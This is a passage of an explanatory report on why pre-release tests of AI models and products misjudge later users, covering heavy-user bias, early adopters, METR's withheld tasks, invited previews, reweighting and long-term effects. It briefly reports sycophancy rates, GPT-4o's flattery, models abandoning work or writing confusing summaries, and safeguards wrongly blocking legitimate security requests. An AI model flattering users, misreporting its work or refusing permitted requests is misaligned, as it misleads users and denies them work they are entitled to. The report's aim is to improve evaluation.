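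Finally, the tests must cover long and interrupted sessions. Testers can leave a session idle past each time limit and then resume it, or interrupt the agent halfway through an edit. They should also continue a conversation until the software has to shorten it. Codex does this by replacing the conversation with a summary, and in OpenAI's evaluations, performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew. Tests that end before the first summary would miss this drop. Engineers can move the software's clock forward instead of waiting for each time limit to pass, provided the cache and the servers use the same simulated time.

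## How test users differ from later users

Test results may not hold after release, even if the software is unchanged, because test users differ from later users. Some people join the test because they use the product every day, others because they like new technology or because the developer invited them. People can also decline to take part, or keep some of their work out of the test. The direction of the resulting error is often predictable.

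### Frequent users

An A/B test includes only people who open the product while the test is running, which favours those who use it often. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, derive the size of this heavy-user bias. Suppose a person uses the product on any given day with probability p, whatever happened on other days. The chance of staying away for one day is 1 − p, and the chance of staying away for all k days of a test is (1 − p)ᵏ. The person therefore enters the test with probability

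1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Average use | Chance of entering a 1-day test | 7-day test | 28-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every other day | 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Once a week | 14% | 66% | 99% |
| Once a month | 3% | 21% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues give the example of a website with 100 heavy users, who visit every day, and 100 light users, who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes all the heavy users but only about 50 light users, so heavy users are half the population but two thirds of the sample. In this example, a week-long test is long enough for the sample to nearly match the population, because it includes about 99 of the 100 light users.

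Real products also have people who visit once a month or less, and with them the bias fades more slowly. Wang and colleagues measure the effect per user per day, averaged over everyone who appeared in the test. People who never appeared add nothing to the total effect during the test, but they still belong in the average. The test therefore divides the right total by too few people:

expected test result = true effect ÷ share of all users who appear in the test

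If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of missing a k-day test, (1 − p)ᵏ, is 1/(k + 1), so the share of users who appear is k/(k + 1). The test then overstates the effect by a fraction 1/k, which is 14% after one week and 7% after two. More generally, the bias is approximately the true effect times f(0)/k, where f(0) is the density of users with p close to zero, so doubling the length of the test roughly halves the bias. On this metric, the test always exaggerates the effect, whether it is a benefit or a harm.

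Because the bias has a known shape, the team can estimate it and subtract it. Let a be the true effect and h(k) the result after k days, and suppose that h(k) = a + b/k for some unknown b. Then k × h(k) = ka + b, and (k − 1) × h(k − 1) = (k − 1)a + b. Subtracting the second from the first removes b:

a = k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1)

With a true effect of 1/3 and p spread evenly, the expected result is 0.35714 after 14 days and 0.35897 after 13. The formula gives 14 × 0.35714 − 13 × 0.35897, or about 0.333. To make the estimate less noisy, Wang and colleagues use a method called the jackknife, in which they leave out each day in turn, recalculate the result from the remaining days, and use the average as h(k − 1).

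In 100 simulated 14-day tests with 1,000 users in each group and a true effect of 1/3, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.0220 on average. The jackknife-corrected estimate was too low by 0.0022, which is within its standard error of 0.0026. When the simulation included a novelty effect, which breaks the method's assumptions, the correction reduced the bias from 0.0373 to 0.0132. The paper also reports that on several real data sets the corrected estimates came closer to the results of long tests, but it gives no figures.

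The correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people use the product. Wang and colleagues recommend checking this by comparing the average number of active days in the two groups. In their experience most experiments pass, but they were writing about ordinary software. An experiment on a new chatbot model may well fail, since some developers choose versions because people come back to them more often.

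How much heavy-user bias matters also depends on whether the team wants an average over users or over conversations. Suppose that in the 200-user example everyone has one conversation on each day of use. Heavy users rate the new version 4 points higher than the old one, and light users rate it 6 points lower. The average over all users is a loss of 1 point, but a one-day test gives (100 × 4 − 50 × 6) / 150, a gain of 0.67. The team would report that users prefer the new version, although the average user likes it less. But heavy users will also have two thirds of the conversations in every later month, so the gain of 0.67 is correct for the average conversation. A team that wants to know how common a behaviour is across conversations can therefore mostly ignore heavy-user bias, as long as people's habits stay the same, but a team that wants to know how many users are better off needs to account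 for it.

### Early adopters

A longer test eventually includes a product's infrequent users, but not people who have yet to adopt the product. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) measured how much early adopters can differ from later ones, using trials of an energy-saving programme from the company Opower. Opower mailed households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and gave tips for saving. By February 2013, the reports had been tested in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households at 58 American electric utilities.

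Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households from the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101, adjusting for differences between the households. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, which is between a fifth and a third of the saving of around 2% of energy use that press reports had given based on the early sites. In a national programme, an error of this size would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

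Part of the decline happened within utilities. They often started with the households that used the most electricity, which also responded most to the reports, and then expanded to others. Results also differed between utilities. Those with richer and more environmentalist customers adopted the programme sooner, and their customers saved more. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the reports worked, or until energy-saving rules became stricter. Their savings were smaller, perhaps because their customers took less notice of what the utility sent them.

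In an even earlier experiment, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. Consistent with the pattern, they found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

Running ten replications around the country reduces the error from differences between sites that average out, but it doesn't correct for the early sites all tending to differ from later ones in the same direction. Suppose the true saving averages 2% among eager utilities and 1.5% among reluctant ones, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point in each group. The average of ten trials at eager utilities has a standard error of 0.16 points, and the average of a hundred has a standard error of 0.05. The hundred trials estimate the 2% more precisely, but they still overstate the saving at reluctant utilities by about half a point.

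Allcott states that a trial's results can validly be used to predict the effect on people outside it if, among people with the same recorded traits, being in the sample is unrelated to how much the treatment affects them. Adjusting for household data did not make this true for Opower. Even with all 111 trials, Allcott found signs that unrecorded traits of the sites still mattered, so an unbiased national forecast might remain impossible.

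A developer that has run five successful beta tests with software companies has good evidence about software companies that like to try new models. A sixth beta test with the same kind of customer would add little. If each group of customers has its own randomised comparison, the developer can sort the results by the date the customers joined. If the effect shrinks from one group to the next, people who join after full release will probably benefit less than earlier customers did on average.

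Early adopters don't always benefit more. Allcott points out that an innovative organisation may already have other good programmes, which leaves less for a new one to improve. A company whose engineers have spent a year building tools around the old model could likewise gain less from the new one than a company that is just starting. Randomised trials are still worth running despite the Opower result, because Allcott found that trials at other sites predicted a site's effect better than non-experimental estimates from that site.

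### Refusals and withheld work

People who decline to take part may be the ones with the most to gain. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

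METR's first study, which used tools from early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In the new experiment, ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, both new results are consistent with AI making no difference.

For an experiment, METR had trouble finding and keeping developers willing to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

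Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take five hours each with or without AI, and the other three each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. Together, the ten tasks take 95 hours without AI and 41 hours with it, a saving of 57%. If the developer submits only the seven tasks that AI doesn't help with, the experiment will show no saving, however carefully METR randomises them.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the tasks they finished would make work without AI look faster than it was. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup, and says they are only very weak evidence of its size.

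That reading holds only if the developers were roughly right about which tasks AI helps with. They withheld the tasks on which they expected to save the most time, and METR's first study had shown that developers' estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, leaving those tasks out would not bias the result much. But developers are unlikely to have merely imagined a difference between two hours and 20, so METR's interpretation is probably correct. The experiment had other problems too. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

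METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might lead more people to follow the rules. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks so nobody can hold any back, though these may be less like the developers' real work. A third option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would ease the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to join.

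Beta testers know that the developer may read their conversations, so they may avoid using the model for sensitive matters. A lawyer may try it on public judgments but not on clients' documents, and someone with an embarrassing illness may ask about it elsewhere. The test would then contain too few sensitive conversations. This is less likely in an ordinary A/B test of a chatbot, where both groups have an AI model and most people have no reason to refuse. The developer can ask testers what they chose not to use the model for, and should record how many people declined the invitation and how many dropped out of each group.

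### Invited organisations and reviewers

Invitation-only tests leave out even more people. OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, who used them through the API and Codex, while ChatGPT users had to wait. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the US government had asked for the limited preview and knew who was taking part. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". According to a Bloomberg count cited by The Stack, 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

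Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that the Daybreak organisations that received the model first, in September, were enterprise customers. OpenAI also supports cyber defence work through Daybreak. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. It quotes praise from the coding-agent company Cognition, the legal AI company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street, among others. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), access for advanced cybersecurity work was at first even narrower, limited to a small number of alpha testers. Wider access for defenders was to follow.

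OpenAI's own staff had used Astra for weeks by then. A page for business customers, also called *GPT-6 Astra*, gives two examples: turning three hours of footage from several cameras into a promotional video, and tracking down a memory problem that was slowing Codex in a test environment.

Organisations that use a model through an API or a coding agent use it for professional work and will seldom ask it about a marriage, a rash or a school essay. Some partners may build apps for the public, but in those apps the model receives the partner's system prompt instead of ChatGPT's. These testers are likely to include few teenagers, lonely people, people with little idea of what a model gets wrong, or people who want to misuse it. A preview limited to them can reveal a great deal about how the model handles coding and legal drafting, but almost nothing about how it treats someone in distress.

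Invited users are also better than most at getting good results. Allcott describes the same problem in medicine. Two large trials of surgery on the carotid artery, in the neck, accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs. Similarly, a professional programmer will often notice when a coding agent has deleted the wrong file, but a beginner may not.

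Invited groups can make a model look worse, too. The GPT-5.6 preview was meant partly to test whether the safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. Suppose they wrongly block 5% of legitimate security requests and 0.1% of other legitimate requests. If 20% of the partners' legitimate requests concern security, the safeguards block 1.08% of the total. If only 1% concern security at full release, the safeguards block about 0.15%. The preview would then overstate how often the average user is wrongly blocked by a factor of about seven. OpenAI also could not learn from the preview how often the safeguards fail to stop real attackers, because it had chosen partners it trusted.

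Reviewers also differ from later users. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion model, Sol, in November, Keverenge reported that people with early access had often seen the models get stuck in unproductive loops, abandon work too soon and write confusing summaries. In one case, days of attempted improvements reportedly left a coding project performing worse than before. Testers also praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed. Some of them had probably tested the models before OpenAI's last-minute changes, which may explain part of the criticism.

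The reviewers' choice of tasks could explain another part. A model has far more chances to get stuck over several days of coding than in a two-minute conversation, so people who ask short questions will probably see fewer loops. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work, so the reviewers' long projects are a reasonable guide to Astra's intended use but a poorer one to Sol's. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such reviews, because reviewers tend to write about the most striking events. The quotations on a launch page have the opposite slant, favoring successes, because the developer picks them.

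Later users also differ from one another, because different people get different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan receive GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and have no access to Sol. Partners' results with Sol therefore don't apply to them. Usage limits also affect what people ask. The standard business plan includes 15 messages a month to OpenAI's Pro models in ordinary chat, and anyone with so few will probably save them for difficult questions. Astra was off by default at launch for companies with an enterprise contract, so its first users there worked for organisations whose administrators had turned it on. A developer needs to define a separate target population for each model and plan.

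The simplest way to cover topics that the invited users miss is to add some randomly chosen users of the relevant plan. If 2% of the randomly chosen users' conversations are about health, a sample of 10,000 will include about 200 of them, while the invited organisations might have supplied none. The developer should analyse the two groups separately, because the invited experts may still be better at finding unusual faults.

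### Google's AI Overviews

Google tested AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results, with both volunteers and ordinary users before the feature had one of the best-known failures at a public launch. Volunteers could opt in to an experimental version from 2023, and Google released the feature to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, users were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks.

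In *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024), Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave the company's explanation for the feature's wrong answers. Google had tested the feature on typical searches and on a share of its normal traffic, and had asked people to try to break it. Reid wrote that this testing could not match millions of people making new kinds of searches, including some apparently designed to produce mistakes. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread. There was little serious writing on the question, and the system relied on a satirical article. Reid also said that many of the screenshots shared online were fake.

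The opt-in trial alone can't explain the failure of AI Overviews at launch, since Google had also tested the feature on ordinary traffic. The launch changed what people searched for, because getting absurd answers from the system had become a popular joke. Google responded by showing fewer overviews for nonsensical questions and limiting their use of satire and forum posts.

Google kept AI Overviews, and by July 2025 it counted more than two billion monthly users. The overviews continued to make mistakes on serious questions. In January 2026, Google removed them for some searches about liver blood tests after The Guardian reported that they gave misleading information about normal results.

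## Reweighting test results to the expected users

A developer that knows how its test users differ from later ones can often correct for the difference by reweighting the results from each group of users. Survey researchers call this post-stratification and use it when, for example, too few young people answer a poll.

Suppose a beta test of a new chatbot version produces 10,000 conversations, and graders look for ones where the model endorses a user's false claim. The figures are invented.

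| Stratum | Conversations in test | Cases | Rate | Share in test | Share at full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 80% | 30% |
| Personal advice | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 20% | 70% |

The test found 48 cases in 10,000 conversations, a rate of 0.48%. At full release, 30% of conversations are expected to come from a group with a 0.1% rate and 70% from a group with a 2% rate. The expected rate is therefore 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 2% = 1.43%, about three times as high as in the test.

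### Choosing the strata

A trait needs its own strata only if its share differs between the test and full release and the behaviour varies with it. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) gives the equivalent rule for randomised trials, where the traits that matter are those that differ between populations and also change the treatment's effect. For example, beta testers may prefer dark screen themes more than other people do, but the theme probably doesn't change the model's replies, so splitting the conversations by theme would only make each stratum smaller.

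Topic often meets both conditions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so the rate across the rest was about 7%. If the share of relationship conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%, and reweighting that treated all personal advice as a single stratum would miss the increase.

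The same study found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. Pushback is still a poor basis for strata, because users push back after reading a reply, and a more flattering model would give them less reason to do so.

The team also has to decide how finely to divide the conversations. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) clustered by topic the prompts behind 135,634 votes on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They tried between 100 and 600 clusters and settled on 400, because smaller clusters gave less precise scores and made it harder to tell models apart. A test of 10,000 conversations, divided equally into 400 clusters, would have only 25 conversations in each.

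### Estimating the target shares

Target shares usually come from traffic logs of the model already in use, but these logs may leave out some users. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded enterprise accounts, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files from their sample of ChatGPT traffic.

The shares of different uses also change over time. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use of claude.ai rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday. Personal use made up 38% of conversations among people who had joined a year earlier and 44% among the newest users. In the June edition, also by Anthropic (2026), personal use was about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

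A developer should therefore use logs from whole weeks, preferably recent ones, and raise the share of personal conversations if it expects the release to attract newcomers. It should also repeat the calculation with other plausible shares. In the example, the forecast is 1.24% if advice makes up 60% of conversations at full release and 1.62% if it makes up 80%.

Sampling error comes on top of this. If r′ is the reweighted rate, w′ a stratum's target share, r its rate in the test and n its number of test conversations, then

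standard error of r′ = √(sum over strata of w′² × r(1 − r) / n)

This gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, so the 95% interval around 1.43% runs from about 1.0% to 1.9%. Almost all the error comes from the 2,000 advice conversations. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the target shares, so the team should report the alternative forecasts next to it.

### When reweighting changes which version wins

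Suppose the developer also ran an A/B comparison within the beta test. The new version's approval rate is 4 percentage points higher than the old one's in programming and 3 points lower in advice. In the test, the new version is ahead by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 points. At full release, it is behind by 0.9 points (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.9).

The two versions tie when advice makes up 4/7 of conversations, or about 57%. The team can therefore choose between them if it has good reason to believe that the share of advice will be above or below 57%, even without an exact forecast of the target shares. If the product can choose a version for each conversation by topic, the company could use the new version only for programming and gain 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points overall.

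Rankings of real models also depend on the mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of LMArena prompts concerned software development or AI, and that models' rankings varied by category. They built a tool that lets people choose their own weights and see the new ranking. Weights can also remove prompts that ordinary users seldom send, such as the 205 versions of a question people use to test models, which asks how many r's are in "strawberry". More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and users picked a winner 79% of the time even though the two replies often barely differed.

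### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes some conversations count for more than others, which makes the result noisier. In the example, each advice conversation gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and each programming conversation gets 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for weighting surveys, gives the standard formula for the loss, due to the statistician Leslie Kish. With g for the weight of each conversation, the effective sample size is

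n_eff = (Σg)² / Σg²

With strata, the effective sample size is n / Σ(w′² / w), where w is a stratum's share of the test and w′ is its share of the expected users. Here the sum is 0.3² / 0.8 + 0.7² / 0.2 = 2.56, so the 10,000 conversations have an effective sample size of about 3,900.

The loss affects the comparison of the two versions. Suppose each version had half of the conversations and an approval rate of about 70%. In the test, the new version led by 2.6 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.8. After reweighting, it trails by 0.9 points, with a margin of 2.9. The team no longer has evidence that the new version is better, but it hasn't shown that the new version is worse. To show that with a deficit of this size, it would need about 100,000 conversations with the same mix.

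Kish's formula is only a guide because, according to *balance* (2023), which describes another weighting package, it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. That is roughly true here for approval, but not for endorsing false claims, which is much more common in the conversations with large weights. For that behaviour, the test is as precise as a random sample of about 2,900 conversations from the target population.

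Most of the loss in effective sample size comes from strata with too few conversations. If advice had made up only 2% of the test, the effective sample would have been about 400. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) points out that having too many people from a group does much less harm, because the surplus data are only wasted.

*PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in language models, averaged results over 24 models, weighting each by how much people used it. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, got 40% of the weight, which made the weighted set equivalent to 5.3 equally weighted models. The researchers kept this average because the imbalance in use was real, but they also repeated the analysis without Luna, which raised that number to 12.4. A developer can likewise repeat its analysis without its largest stratum to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

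Labelling more conversations restores some precision, but human labels are expensive. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine a few human labels with a cheap automatic score for every item. Within a stratum,

estimated rate = rate among labelled items − β × (average score of labelled items − average score of all items)

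Suppose people label 500 of the 2,000 advice conversations and find the behaviour in 2.4%. An automatic grader flags 6% of those 500 but only 5% of all 2,000, so the labelled sample probably has too many bad conversations by chance. The correction subtracts this 1-point difference multiplied by β, which the team estimates from the labelled conversations. If β is 0.3, the corrected rate is 2.4% − 0.3 × 1% = 2.1%. A grader that flags too many conversations doesn't bias the estimate, because the excess appears in both of its averages and cancels out.

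If the score explains half the variation in the human labels, the 500 labels give about as precise an estimate as 800 would without the score. Even a perfect grader couldn't raise the precision beyond that of 2,000 labels, because the test had only 2,000 advice conversations. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on rates within strata but developed the reweighted version only in theory.

### The two assumptions

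Reweighting is correct, apart from sampling error, under two assumptions. Let S = 1 if a conversation is in the test, let X be its stratum, and let Y(a) be its outcome if the user has version a. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, state the assumptions as follows:

- Exchangeability: Y(a) is independent of S, given X.
- Positivity: if P(X = x) > 0, then P(S = 1 | X = x) > 0.

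Exchangeability means that, within each stratum, being in the test is unrelated to the outcome. Positivity means that every stratum in the target population has some chance of appearing in the test.

Allcott uses a weaker version of exchangeability, which requires only that S be unrelated to the effect, Y(1) − Y(0). An estimated effect can therefore hold for the expected users even when an estimated prevalence doesn't. If testers write clearer prompts than the expected users will, and this raises approval of both versions by 5 points, the measured difference between the versions is still correct, but each approval rate is 5 points too high. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020) lists several versions of the assumption, including one that requires only the averages to match.

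Degtiar and Rose call the problem generalisability when the study population is part of the target population, as in an A/B test on 1% of a chatbot's users. They call it transportability when the study population is at least partly outside the target population, as when a company uses a beta test with law firms to predict how a model will behave with the public. In that case, the strata can't be defined by a trait that completely separates the two populations, such as working for one of the invited firms, because no stratum would contain people from both.

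### When testers differ within a stratum

Anthropic's March data show how exchangeability can fail. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 after also adjusting for model, type of use and country. Experienced users may have learned to write better prompts, or people who got poor results may have left. Either way, a test on long-standing users would overstate newcomers' success even after reweighting by task.

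The developer can add length of membership to the strata because it records when people joined, but it can't add traits it hasn't recorded. In Opower's trials, unrecorded traits still mattered after Allcott's adjustments.

Suppose half of the beta testers' advice questions are made up to try out the model, and real questions at full release have a rate of 3% instead of 2%. The true overall rate is then 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 3% = 2.13%. The reweighted forecast of 1.43% is 0.7 points too low, and its 95% interval does not contain the true rate.

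The 2021 paper *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* expresses how bad this problem is as a bias-adjusted effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same average squared error. In the example, it is about 390 for the test of 10,000 conversations. For a test of a million conversations with the same testers, it would be only about 425, because more data reduce the sampling error but not the bias.

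The developer can't calculate this before release because it doesn't know the true rate, but it can look for warning signs in data from the old version. Degtiar and Rose describe checks that compare outcomes for people inside and outside a study who received the same treatment. A developer can usually make this comparison because it has old-version conversations from both testers and other users. If the old version's rate in advice conversations was 2% for people who later joined the beta and 3% for other users, the testers differ in some way that the strata don't account for. If the two rates match, exchangeability is more plausible, though the new version could still affect the groups differently.

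### Bounds for a group missing from the test

Positivity fails when a group is missing from the test altogether. Suppose teenagers will account for 10% of conversations at full release but the beta excluded them, while the other 90% have the mix in the example. If r is the unknown rate among teenagers, the overall rate is

0.9 × 1.43% + 0.1 × r = 1.29% + 0.1 × r

Since r must be between 0 and 100%, the overall rate must be between 1.29% and 11.29%, before allowing for sampling error. The width of this range always equals the missing group's share. The team can narrow the range by adding an assumption. For example, if the team is confident that the rate among teenagers is at most 10%, five times the rate in advice conversations, the upper bound falls to 2.29%.

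Leaving teenagers out and rescaling the other shares to 100% gives 1.43% again. This is a valid forecast for the whole release only if teenagers have the same rate as everyone else.

The bounds for an effect are twice as wide, because a difference in approval can range from −100 to +100 points. The new version's overall result would be between −10.8 and +9.2 points. A break-even figure is more useful. Before counting teenagers, the new version is behind by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points, so it would have to lead by more than 8.1 points among them to come out ahead overall. The team can judge whether a lead that large is plausible, or run a small test with teenagers.

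### Experiments whose population shifts during the test

The 2025 paper on ongoing sampling by Wang and colleagues proposes a way to correct for heavy-user bias and other shifts in the mix of participants while an A/B test is running. The platform has records of its users, including those who haven't yet opened the product during the test. For each combination of recorded traits, such as age and login days per week, the method estimates the probability π that a person has entered the test by a given day. It does this with survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Here the event is a user's first appearance in the test.

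The lowest π in any group determines the stage of the test. With the thresholds that Wang and colleagues used in their main example, the stages are:

- Unstable (lowest π up to 0.5): the team should keep the test running and draw no conclusions about the whole population.
- Overlapping (from 0.5 to 0.9): the team can stop if it gives each participant a weight of 1/π.
- Representative (above 0.9): the team can compare the two groups without weights, which gives a less noisy result.

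Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users are programmers and 70% want advice, with effects on approval of +4 and −3 points as before.

| Day | Programmers who have entered | Advice users who have entered | Stage | Result without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | Unstable | +2.0 |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | Overlapping | −0.3 |
| 9 | 98% | 92% | Representative | −0.8 |

On day 4, the weights are 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 for programmers and 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 for advice users, and the weighted result is the correct −0.9.

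Something similar happened in a nine-day test on the Chinese platform WeChat with 333,870 participants. The new version of a search engine prioritized the kind of content a user had viewed in the previous week. After four days, it seemed to increase clicks, but from the fifth day the effect was no longer statistically significant. Heavy users had arrived first, and the algorithm had more of their history to work with. The ordinary estimate took two days longer than the weighted one to show no significant effect.

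Wang and colleagues then applied the method to 600 WeChat experiments that had run for more than three weeks on average, and treated the final results as the truth. By that standard, 90 of the new versions had a real effect and 510 did not. Stopping as soon as the sample was large enough, as many companies do, detected 36% of the real effects and wrongly found a benefit in 11% of the other versions. Stopping at the overlapping stage and applying the weights detected 46%, with a false positive rate of 9%. Waiting until the representative stage detected 49%, with a false positive rate of 8% at the 0.9 threshold.

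The representative stage uses no weighting, so the last improvement comes from waiting for more people and a better mix of them. WeChat built the method into its testing system in 2025, and the average length of an experiment grew from 8.2 days in the year before to 9.9 days in the year after.

The method still missed about half of the real effects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the 600 experiments were not a representative selection, since only long experiments with stable results could be used to establish a "true" answer. The method also assumes exchangeability, that users don't affect one another, and that each user's response stays the same over time. It can't account for people who join the product after release, because they are not yet on the platform's list of users. It also can't be applied to an invitation-only beta, because people without an invitation will never enter,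 however long the test runs.

### Reweighting or recruiting

A representative sample avoids much of this loss of precision. If 70% of the 10,000 test conversations had been about advice, the 95% margin of error for the overall rate would have been 0.23 points instead of 0.43. To match that with the original mix, the team would need about 34,000 conversations. Adding 5,000 advice conversations to the original 10,000 would also bring the margin down to about 0.23 points, with less than half as many conversations in total.

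The extra conversations should come from randomly chosen users, since 5,000 more from the same volunteers would leave any bias in place. Degtiar and Rose describe the ideal study as one that samples people at random from the target population and then randomly assigns the treatment, but they say this is usually infeasible. A company with an established chatbot can run such a study much more easily than a hospital can, because it can switch 1% of its accounts to the new version without asking anyone to travel or sign up.

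Hadfield and Konya argue that reweighting is no substitute for representative sampling. Reweighting reduces precision and cannot make up for groups missing from the test, and they warn that large weights also make a result sensitive to a few unusual cases. In the example, one extra case in an advice conversation changes the forecast more than nine times as much as one in a programming conversation.

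Even a random sample represents only the people who use the product during the test. If the share of personal conversations rises by seven percentage points over the next three months, as it did at Anthropic, the developer can update its forecast by reweighting the existing results instead of running another test. This works only for strata in which the test has enough conversations, so recruitment should focus on groups that will be common at full release but are scarce among the volunteers.

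## Effects that appear with longer use and more users

A one-week test on a random sample can still mislead, because people and models behave differently after long use, and because some effects depend on how many people have the new version. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) give an example from web search in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*. If a search engine's results get worse, people search more at first and give up on it later, so a team that compared versions by the number of searches in one week would choose the worse one.

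### Novelty and learning

A novelty effect fades as people get used to a change. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "primacy" for the opposite effect, in which engagement grows over time. Both are forms of user learning, in which users change while the product stays the same.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it basically impossible to measure learning for the ads on Google's search pages by running a long test and watching how the difference between the versions changed. The difference also changed with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and even small changes of that kind could hide the learning.

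Google uses a "post-period" to measure how experience with a version changes users' later behavior. Two groups use different versions, typically for about three months, and then Google gives both groups the same version. Any difference that remains must come from what the groups experienced earlier. Google also compares the groups before the test, while both use the same version, to check that they started out alike.

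Suppose that after 12 weeks, people using a chatbot's new version check 20% of the sources it cites, and people using the old version check 30%. Everyone then gets the old version, and the first group checks 25% while the second still checks 30%. About half of the 10-point difference was therefore a habit people had learned, and the rest came directly from the new version, which may display its sources less prominently.

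A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so Google added a second design. Each day, it gave the new version to a fresh random group of people who otherwise had the old one. On day 60, for example, the team could compare people who had used the new version for 60 days with people who had it only for that day. Both groups had the same version that day, so the team could track learning as it happened.

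Google found that people became more willing to click on ads after seeing good ones and less willing after seeing poor ones. Across ten changes to the ads system, this willingness shifted quickly at first and then more slowly towards a new level, following a roughly exponential curve. The effects on phones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads there by about half over two years, although a short test might have favoured showing more.

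The post-period may work less well for chatbots. Few people notice a slightly different number of ads, but ChatGPT's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days. If a developer takes away a model that users have grown used to, the users' annoyance may affect the measurements. The daily design avoids this problem because the long-term users keep the new version throughout.

Long tests have other problems, which Dmitriev and colleagues illustrate with several of Microsoft's experiments. Websites often recognise visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser. If someone deletes their cookies, the test may count them as a new participant and show them the other version. Identifying people by their accounts mostly prevents this, except when they have several accounts or use the product without logging in.

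Survivorship bias is harder to avoid because people who dislike the new version tend to leave. The average rating then rises even though nobody has changed their mind, just as Meta's depth metric can rise when light users leave. The team should therefore include everyone it assigned to a version in the analysis, record zero use for those who left, and ask some of them why.

A measured effect can also change over time without any learning by users. The heavy-user bias that Wang and colleagues describe makes an effect shrink as infrequent users join the test, which looks just like a fading novelty effect. Analysts can tell the two apart by following only the people who entered on the first day, at least for that group, which is mostly frequent users.

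### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

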